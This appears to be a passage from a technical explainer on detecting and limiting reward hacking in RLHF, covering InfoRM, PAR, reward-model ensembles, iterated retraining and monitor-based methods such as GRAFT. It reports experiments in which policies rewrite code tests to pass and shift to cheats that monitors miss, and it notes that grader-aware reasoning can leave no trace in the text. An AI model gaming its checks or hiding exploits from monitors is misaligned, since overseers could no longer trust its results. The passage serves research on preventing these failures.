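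GPT-4 decided which responses counted as reward hacking. Its instructions listed three signs: severe repetition, refusing a harmless request out of excessive caution, and wandering far from the question. These are real failures that earlier reports of reward hacking had emphasized, but they are easy to see. A fluent answer that flatters the user or confidently states a falsehood shows none of these signs, so GPT-4 would have counted it as normal. The experiments therefore support the test as a detector of conspicuous failures, but they provide little evidence about whether it detects subtle ones, which are harder for people to catch by reading.

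How clearly hacked responses stand out from normal ones depends on the distance used. The 2024 version grouped the rollouts into clusters and measured the straight-line distance from each cluster's center to the nearest SFT response. In one run, this index jumped between steps 600 and 700, when outliers appeared. In the later comparison on Llama 2, hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily under straight-line distance but separated clearly under Mahalanobis distance. Unlike the older index, the newer measure also has a natural starting point, the share expected by chance.

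The method does not work with a standard reward model. When Miao and colleagues tried it on one, the responses were more scattered, and those far from the center were often not examples of reward hacking. They conclude that the method depends on InfoRM's compressed latent vector, so a developer can't simply apply it to an existing reward model.

But the reward model that flags the rollouts doesn't have to be the one that trains the policy. In the experiments, many of the flagged responses came from policies trained against a standard reward model, with InfoRM used only to examine them. Used this way, InfoRM resembles a held-out reward model and, like one, may share the training reward model's biases. A bias toward a feature already common in SFT responses is especially easy to miss, since the test only measures how far responses depart from the SFT ones.

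The 2024 paper lists delay as a limitation, because the developer has to generate responses to a set of test prompts and run them through InfoRM before the index can rise. Even so, the signal came early enough to help in one of the later tests, where stopping a run against a standard reward model when the outlier share rose gave a better policy, as judged by GPT-4, than a full run with a KL penalty.

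### Using the distance as a penalty

The same distance can replace the KL penalty during training. Miao and colleagues subtract it from the reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \gamma\, D(x,y)$$

A good answer in unfamiliar wording can get a large KL penalty. The latent penalty depends instead on how InfoRM represents the response, so a policy could rephrase its answers freely as long as they still resembled SFT responses in the features that matter for preference.

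A strength γ of 0.1 worked best. With 128 latent numbers, an ordinary response has a distance of about 11.3, so it loses 1.13 points. A response at the 1 per cent threshold has a distance of about 13 and loses 1.3 points, so mild outliers lose only about 0.17 points more than ordinary responses. A response at a distance of 30 would lose 3 points, enough that most extreme exploits would no longer raise the reward.

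GPT-4 compared two Llama 2 policies trained with InfoRM, one with the latent penalty and one with a KL penalty. On helpfulness prompts, it preferred the latent-penalty policy in 57 per cent of comparisons and the KL-penalty policy in 13 per cent, with the rest tied. On prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, the margin was much smaller, 30 per cent to 24. Results for the other three models followed the same pattern. The KL penalty seems to restrain the policy about as well as the latent penalty on the provoking prompts, where reward hacking is most common, but to reduce response quality more on other prompts.

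Penalizing the distance during training makes it less useful for monitoring, so a developer who does this needs another measure to watch. Policies trained with the penalty had a very low share of outliers, which the paper offers as evidence that they hacked less. But the penalty lowers that share directly, so it would probably be low even if the policy had found an exploit that doesn't make the latent vector an outlier. The GPT-4 comparisons are better evidence because the penalty doesn't act on them directly.

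### The policy's activations

The reward model receives only the prompt and the finished response. If two policies write the same wrong answer to the same prompt, one by mistake and the other because it predicts the grader will accept it, the reward model's activations and score are the same for both. Any difference would be in the policies' own activations as they write.

A simple monitor for these activations works much like a scalar head. The developer collects hidden vectors from responses known to involve an exploit and from clean ones, then fits one set of weights that separates the two groups. The weighted sum for a new rollout estimates how closely it resembles the exploit group, and the monitor can compute it at every token, before the response is complete. Some of the cases that Anthropic's monitor for grader awareness detected left no trace in the text, so no reward model could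 have found them.

The policy is less stable than the reward model because its weights change with every update. A monitor fitted at step 100 may no longer work at step 500, so the developer has to test it again on labeled rollouts from later checkpoints. Fitting the monitor also requires examples of the exploit, whereas InfoRM's test needs only ordinary SFT responses. If the monitor's output becomes part of the reward, training can favor policies that exploit a flaw without triggering the monitor.

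### A reward function reconstructed from behavior

The policy's behavior is another source of evidence. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain a system's behavior. IR3, published in February 2026, similarly reconstructs a reward function from the policy's behavior. For RLHF, the formula behind DPO offers a simple way to do this. If the policy is fully trained, the first of two responses has a reward that exceeds the second's by β times the logarithm of the factor by which training changed the odds of the first over the second.

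In the invented training log from the previous section, the share of responses that open with praise rose from 2 to 58 per cent. The odds of praise therefore rose by a factor of about 68, and the natural logarithm of 68 is about 4.2. If the KL penalty's β was 0.05, the policy behaves as if opening with praise added about 0.2 points to the reward (0.05 × 4.2).

The paired test on the reward model put the value of praise at 1.5 points. This figure and the lower one from the reconstructed reward can both be right. At that β, a bonus of 1.5 points would eventually multiply the odds by $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion, so the policy has learned only a small part of the incentive by step 600. The reconstructed reward reflects only what the policy has learned so far, so a developer who relied on it alone would underestimate the flaw in the reward model and how much further training could push the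 policy.

However, the reconstruction covers things that the reward model can't show. It reflects every influence on the policy, including rule-based checks, AI judges, user ratings and the way training combined them. The problem with the GPT-4o update came from a combination of changes, so inspecting any one reward signal might not have revealed it. The reconstruction also reflects habits that spread beyond the prompts where they were rewarded. A reward reconstructed from ChatGPT conversations without the Nerdy personality would have included a preference for goblins, even though the signal that produced it applied to conversations with that personality.

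If the policy's responses become longer and contain more praise, its behavior alone doesn't show which feature was rewarded, just as the original comparisons didn't. The developer can apply the paired test to the policy by writing pairs of responses that differ only in praise or only in length, then comparing their probabilities under the policy and the reference model. Scoring the same pairs with the frozen reward model shows whether the habit came from it.

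## Limiting the damage once over-optimization appears

When people start to prefer an earlier checkpoint, the simplest response is to go back to it. In the invented training log, the team would return to step 300 and lose only the computing time spent since then. If the team has used paired tests to trace the bad habit to one of several reward signals, it can also remove that signal, as OpenAI did with the one that favored goblins. A reward model that supplies most of the reward for open-ended tasks is harder to remove. The team can instead use it for fewer steps, limit how much a high score adds to the reward, combine it with other reward models, or retrain it on new comparisons.

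### Using the reward model for fewer steps

DeepSeek used its reward models only briefly when it trained DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that learned mainly from rule-based rewards. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the last reinforcement learning stage ran for 1,700 steps and used preference rewards only in the final 400. The team had found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking.

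The preferences for the helpfulness reward model came from DeepSeek-V3, not people. It judged each pair of responses four times, with their order shuffled, and the team kept 66,000 pairs with a clear average verdict. The team also kept the preferred and rejected responses comparable in length across the dataset, so that the reward model would be less likely to learn to favor length. They trained a separate safety reward model on responses labeled safe or unsafe.

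In the first reinforcement learning stage, each step used 32 prompts with 16 responses each, or 512 rollouts. The last stage kept most of the first stage's settings, and if batch size was one of them, its final 400 steps used 204,800 of the stage's 870,400 rollouts. The reward models scored only some of the rollouts in those 400 steps, because the mathematics, coding and logic prompts in the same batches had rule-based rewards. If prompts were sampled in proportion to their numbers in the training data, the reward models scored a little under half of the 204,800, or roughly 90,000 to 100,000.

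Even the upper figure is a little below InstructGPT's 256,000. The difference in updates is larger. DeepSeek's policy changed 400 times under the preference rewards, while InstructGPT's changed 4,000 times. The KL penalty probably did little to restrain DeepSeek's policy, because its coefficient in the first stage was only 0.001 and the team replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps.

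In a plot of reward hacking in the supplement to the DeepSeek-R1 paper, the helpfulness reward rises over about 700 steps while the policy's results on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, get worse. This is good evidence that the policy lost some reasoning ability, but not that its answers became less helpful to ordinary users. The helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary of each response, not the reasoning before it, which may be why a better score did not protect the reasoning.

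Over the whole last stage, the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well it follows general instructions, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, and its score on the similar Arena-Hard rose from 75.6 to 92.3. Most mathematics and coding scores rose by much less. A GPT-4 model judged both general tests, and DeepSeek had used Arena-Hard's prompt format to label the helpfulness pairs. Some of the improvement on these two tests may therefore come from the model learning what scores well under that style of judging.

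Training against a reward model for only a few steps requires nothing extra, but the team gives up any real improvement that later steps would have brought. The right number of steps depends on the reward model, the batch size and the learning rate, so another developer can't simply copy the 400 steps used here. A stronger KL penalty involves a similar tradeoff, because in the test by Gao and colleagues it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier.

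### Limiting how much a high score can earn

Very high scores deserve less trust than moderate ones, so a team can keep the reward model and reduce what the policy gains from them. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a method called Preference As Reward (PAR). It compares the score of the policy's response with the score of a reference response to the same prompt, and passes the difference through the function from the Bradley–Terry model:

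$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The result is the reward model's predicted chance that a person would prefer the policy's response over the reference response, so it lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the reference scores 1. A response that scores 2 gets 0.73, one that scores 7 gets 0.998, and one that scores 11 gets 0.99995. The policy gains a lot from moving from 1 to 2 and almost nothing from moving from 7 to 11. Subtracting the reference's score also removes the arbitrary offset between prompts. Fu and colleagues found that one reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten, and that results were much worse without one.

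Bounding the reward also makes a KL penalty relatively stronger. With PAR, the rare flaw that added 10 points to a response's score in the earlier example could add at most 0.5 to a response that would otherwise tie with the reference. If the policy came to produce only responses of a kind that started at one in a thousand, the KL divergence would be 6.9 nats, and the penalty at β = 0.1 would be 0.69 points. Exploiting the flaw on every prompt would therefore no longer increase the reward after the penalty. The penalty also cancels a larger share of any real improvement, so a team that bounds the reward has to choose β again.

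Fu and colleagues tested PAR with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using PPO and two public preference datasets. They measured each policy's win rate against the SFT model, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. On one dataset, ordinary PPO kept raising the proxy score, but the win rate began to fall once that score reached about 6.0. The win rate also began to fall at about that score with several other ways of rescaling the reward. Policies trained with PAR stayed below that score, and their win rate showed no such fall. The threshold of 6.0 applies only to this reward model.

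The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for some of the methods, first after one pass through the training prompts and then at the checkpoint that did best on a separate test set.

| Method | End of the pass | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Log-sigmoid of the score | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Rescaling between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 69.0% |
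| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

If a team trained to the end without checking, ordinary PPO would give it a useless policy and PAR a good one. If it saved checkpoints and picked the best, the two methods would do about equally well, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR doesn't raise peak performance. They present it as a way to lengthen the period in which it is safe to stop training. In a longer run of two passes, PAR kept its high win rate while the rescaling method's fell.

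PAR may be less useful with GRPO. Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking under GRPO even without PAR, and suggest this is because GRPO has no value network, which very large rewards can destabilize. If so, the training algorithm caused part of the collapse under PPO, and that part might not recur with a stronger policy or a different reward model.

A bound also does little about small errors. If praise adds 1.5 points to the score of a response that would otherwise tie with the reference, its PAR reward rises from 0.50 to 0.82, which is still a strong incentive. A bound can remove the incentive for extreme exploits, but the team needs better data to stop the reward model from favoring praise.

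### Scoring with several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a response that fools one of them will probably not fool the rest. In 2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compared three ways of combining the scores of *k* reward models. Mean scoring takes the average. Worst-case scoring takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted scoring takes the average and subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

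$$r_{\text{UW}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average, and λ sets how strongly disagreement counts. The invented scores below show the differences for five reward models, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sound answer | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| An answer that one model overrates | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 6.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | −0.82 |
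| An answer that all five overrate | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

Mean scoring ranks the answer that one model overrated above the sound answer, while worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring rank it below. None of the three methods detects the answer that every model overrated. The drawback of worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring is that they penalize a good answer when one model wrongly scores it low.

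The 2023 experiments used a large reward model in place of human judges, as Gao and colleagues had done, but reversed a quarter of the labels in some runs to imitate disagreement between raters. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and each of the five reward models in the main runs had 44 million. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the cautious methods showed no over-optimization, while mean scoring over-optimized when the labels were noisy. Using an ensemble raised the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones.

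With PPO, the cautious methods reduced over-optimization on their own but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably reduce quality. A single reward model required a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

These results probably overstate how well ensembles work, because the gold model's errors counted as quality. With real comparisons, every reward model in the ensemble can also learn the raters' shared tastes. The five models started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons, differing only in the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data.

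In the subtitle of their paper from the same year, Eisenstein and colleagues replied that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". They found that reward models from one pretraining run tend to give high scores to each other's top-ranked responses, which helps explain why. Pretraining several models separately would make their errors more varied, but it takes far more compute than fine-tuning one model several times. It also wouldn't remove errors that come from the comparisons used to train the reward models.

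Scoring every rollout five times also takes a lot of compute. Averaging the weights of several reward models into one takes less. Fu and colleagues tried this with five reward models, and after one pass the policy had a win rate of 60.7 per cent, compared with 0.1 for ordinary PPO and 70.8 for PAR. The policy's performance declined in the two-pass run.

### Retraining on the current policy's responses

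New comparisons between the current policy's responses can correct an error that every existing reward model shares, as long as the raters notice it. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit. Suppose a team covers a total distance *d* from the SFT model in *k* equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one. If every round follows the same curve from its own starting point, the total gold score is

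$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d) + \beta d\log k$$

The first part is the gold score from a single round, so retraining adds β*d* log *k*. In the earlier example with invented coefficients, a single round peaked at a gold score of 1.08. Covering the same distance in two rounds would give 1.82, in three 2.26, and in four 2.57. Each extra round adds less than the one before, even though the formula assumes that α and β never get worse and that the distances add up.

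In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a 410-million-parameter policy through four rounds of RLHF, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. In each round they collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions and ended with 6,000 steps of PPO. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but most of the improvement had come by the third. Some over-optimization remained after the fourth with every version of the method they tried.

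The best version trained each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far. Later reward models therefore had more data as well as newer data, so this version's success alone doesn't show that the newer responses matter. But a version that used only the latest comparisons kept the amount of data constant and also did much better than the first round. At distances beyond about 200 nats, the first round's gold score fell below zero, while the fourth round's stayed positive in both versions. The first reward model may have been unusually weak, however, because 1,000 comparisons is below the threshold that Gao and colleagues found.

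The starting policy also mattered, and restarting from the SFT model in every round was the most reliable choice. When the policy continued from the end of the previous round, it often failed to recover from earlier over-optimization, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The prediction by Gao and colleagues assumes that training continues in this way, so it is probably too optimistic for a policy already past its peak. A team that retrains its reward model should therefore return to an earlier checkpoint before resuming training.

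Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from successive rounds. Averaging their scores gave no significant improvement over using the latest model alone. Worst-case scoring and averaging both improved when the reward models grew from 70 to 160 million parameters, and came close to pooling all the comparisons. These models are tiny by current standards, so the ranking of methods could change at larger sizes. Pooling also requires more training each round because the dataset keeps growing, and a real project has to pay people for each new batch of labels.

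### Updating the reward model at every step

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* presents R2M, a method that needs no new labels. A small added attention component gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden vectors for each response. After every policy update, R2M adjusts that component and the scalar head and keeps the rest of the reward model frozen. As training goes on, the score depends more on the policy's hidden vectors and less on the reward model's original representation of the text.

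The researchers combined R2M with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each response with the average of the others in its group. Compared with RLOO alone, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points and the length-adjusted rate by 2.9 to 6.1 points. On Reddit summaries, the gain was 6.3 points. R2M adds little computation because it changes only a small part of the reward model.

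R2M is weak as a correction because it builds its training pairs from the reward model's own scores. For each prompt, it treats the response with the highest current score as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. If the reward model overrates praise, a response that opens with praise will often be the preferred one, and the update will train the reward model to favor it further. R2M may help the reward model follow changes in the policy's responses, but unlike the updates in the Atari experiments, it adds no outside evidence about whether those responses are good.

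### What happens when a check becomes part of the reward

If a team subtracts points whenever a good detector for some exploit fires, the policy gains by avoiding detection, either by giving up the exploit or by finding a version the detector misses. InfoRM's latent penalty has the same problem.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu et al., 2026) demonstrates the effect with a small question-answering task. A correct answer earns 1 point, and on some prompts each use of "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed" earns another 0.1. The monitor, a program that flags unwanted behavior, detects all of these words except "indeed". Without a penalty for flagged behavior, the policy learned to use both "actually" and "indeed". With the penalty, it learned to use "indeed" consistently, because "A banana is indeed yellow" still earned the full 1.1 points. A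 larger penalty would not have helped, because it would not have applied to that answer.

The same pattern appeared with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on an arithmetic puzzle. The model had to combine given numbers into a target value and return its solution with the code that tests it, so it could cheat by rewriting the test. The monitor detected tests rewritten to always pass, but not tests rewritten to allow a number to be reused. After training with a penalty, the model never used the detectable cheat, so the monitor showed no cheating. Yet the model allowed reuse in about 26 per cent of its responses, up from 1.6 per cent before reinforcement learning. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

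In six small tasks with a 135-million-parameter model, discarding flagged rollouts led to high rates of undetectable cheating, just as penalties did. The cheats that weren't flagged stayed in the training data and earned high rewards.

### Training flagged behavior into removable parameters

In October 2026, Ward and colleagues proposed GRAFT, a method that uses the monitor without changing the reward. It adds two sets of new neurons to each MLP layer of a frozen language model: RETAIN, for behavior the developer wants to keep, and FORGET, for behavior the developer wants to remove. Both are active when the policy generates its ordinary rollouts, and the monitor's verdict on each rollout determines which of them that rollout changes.

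| Type of rollout | RETAIN neurons | FORGET neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged | Updated | Updated |
| Flagged | Unchanged | Updated at double strength |
| From a separate task where cheating is impossible | Updated | Switched off |

After training, the developer deletes the FORGET neurons. The separate task, which consisted of ordinary programming problems in the puzzle experiment, gives the model practice at working without them. Flagged rollouts keep their full reward, so the policy has no incentive to hide the behavior from the monitor.

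With both sets active, Qwen3-8B used the detectable cheat in up to 38 per cent of its responses. Deleting the FORGET neurons reduced cheating of every kind to nearly zero. On a version of the puzzle that can't be cheated, the model still solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before reinforcement learning, a gain that matched the best alternatives. Deleting neurons was not enough without the monitor's routing. When the researchers let every rollout update both sets and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22 per cent of the time.

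The undetectable cheats did not spread in this experiment, although the monitor never flagged them. Ward and colleagues suggest that this was because the detectable cheat already earned full reward, so another cheat could not increase it. This explanation may not apply to reward models. The puzzle's reward is pass or fail, but a reward model can add points for praise and further points for length, so a policy that has learned one exploit can still raise its reward by learning the other. GRAFT also worked in small tasks where rewards for different behaviors add up, but in those tasks the researchers used the monitor as a penalty in fewer than half of the training steps.

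They also tried a version for supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B, using records of AI agents doing programming tasks. Half the records contained cheating, and labels identified only a fifth of those. When a prompt told the trained model to cheat, it did so on none of 99 new tasks, compared with about 30 per cent for a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Without such a prompt, models trained with most of the methods rarely cheated, and the experiment could not clearly separate the methods. The researchers trained each model only once.

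GRAFT may remove some useful skills when the developer deletes the FORGET neurons, because unflagged good responses update both sets of neurons. Simple penalties often gave better performance on the intended task. If the policy comes to cheat in every rollout, there are no good responses left to learn from. The method also fails if what the FORGET neurons learn from detected cheats doesn't extend to undetected ones. In two of the six small tasks, performance fell almost to zero when the researchers left out the extra practice that the policy gets without the FORGET neurons.

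The reinforcement learning experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters, single-turn tasks and monitors with simple, fixed blind spots. None used a language model as the monitor. Ward and colleagues chose tasks in which penalties were known to fail, so their results don't indicate how often penalties fail in practice. They also didn't test GRAFT against a reward model trained on comparisons. The hard part there would be building a monitor that recognizes flattery or unsupported confidence.

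### Keeping some checks out of training

A team can include some detectors in the reward. A penalty for repeated phrases can prevent an obvious failure with almost no downside, and Ward and colleagues suggest using some monitors for penalties and others for routing. But at least one check for the same kind of failure should not influence which rollouts the policy learns from. If a team penalizes length, for example, people can still compare the policy's answers with those from an earlier checkpoint to see whether the policy has replaced padding with something else they dislike.

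Keeping a check separate from the reward also requires careful training code. Monitors can look for signs of misbehavior in a model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes before its answer. According to the forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8 per cent of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time. Developers who rely on a separate check therefore need to test regularly that neither its verdicts nor the text it reads can affect the reward.
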